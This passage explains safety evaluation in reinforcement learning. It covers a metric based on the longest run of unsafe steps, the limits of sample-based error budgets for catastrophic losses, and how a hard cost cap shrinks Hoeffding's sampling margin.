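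A different measure of cost helps only partly. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. This distinguishes a robot that briefly touches a forbidden area from one that stays inside it, even if their total costs are similar. However, it still misses events that don't occur in any episode.

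Wu and colleagues state that their error budget does not bound catastrophic losses. For those, engineers need evidence from outside the sample. They can search deliberately for situations that cause the harm, or limit how bad an episode can get with something like a speed governor or a spending cap. A hard cap also reduces the provable sampling margin, which is proportional to the largest possible cost. If a cap lowers that cost from 1,000 to 50, Hoeffding's margin for 100 episodes falls from 152 to 7.6, close to the 7 that the normal approximation gave.
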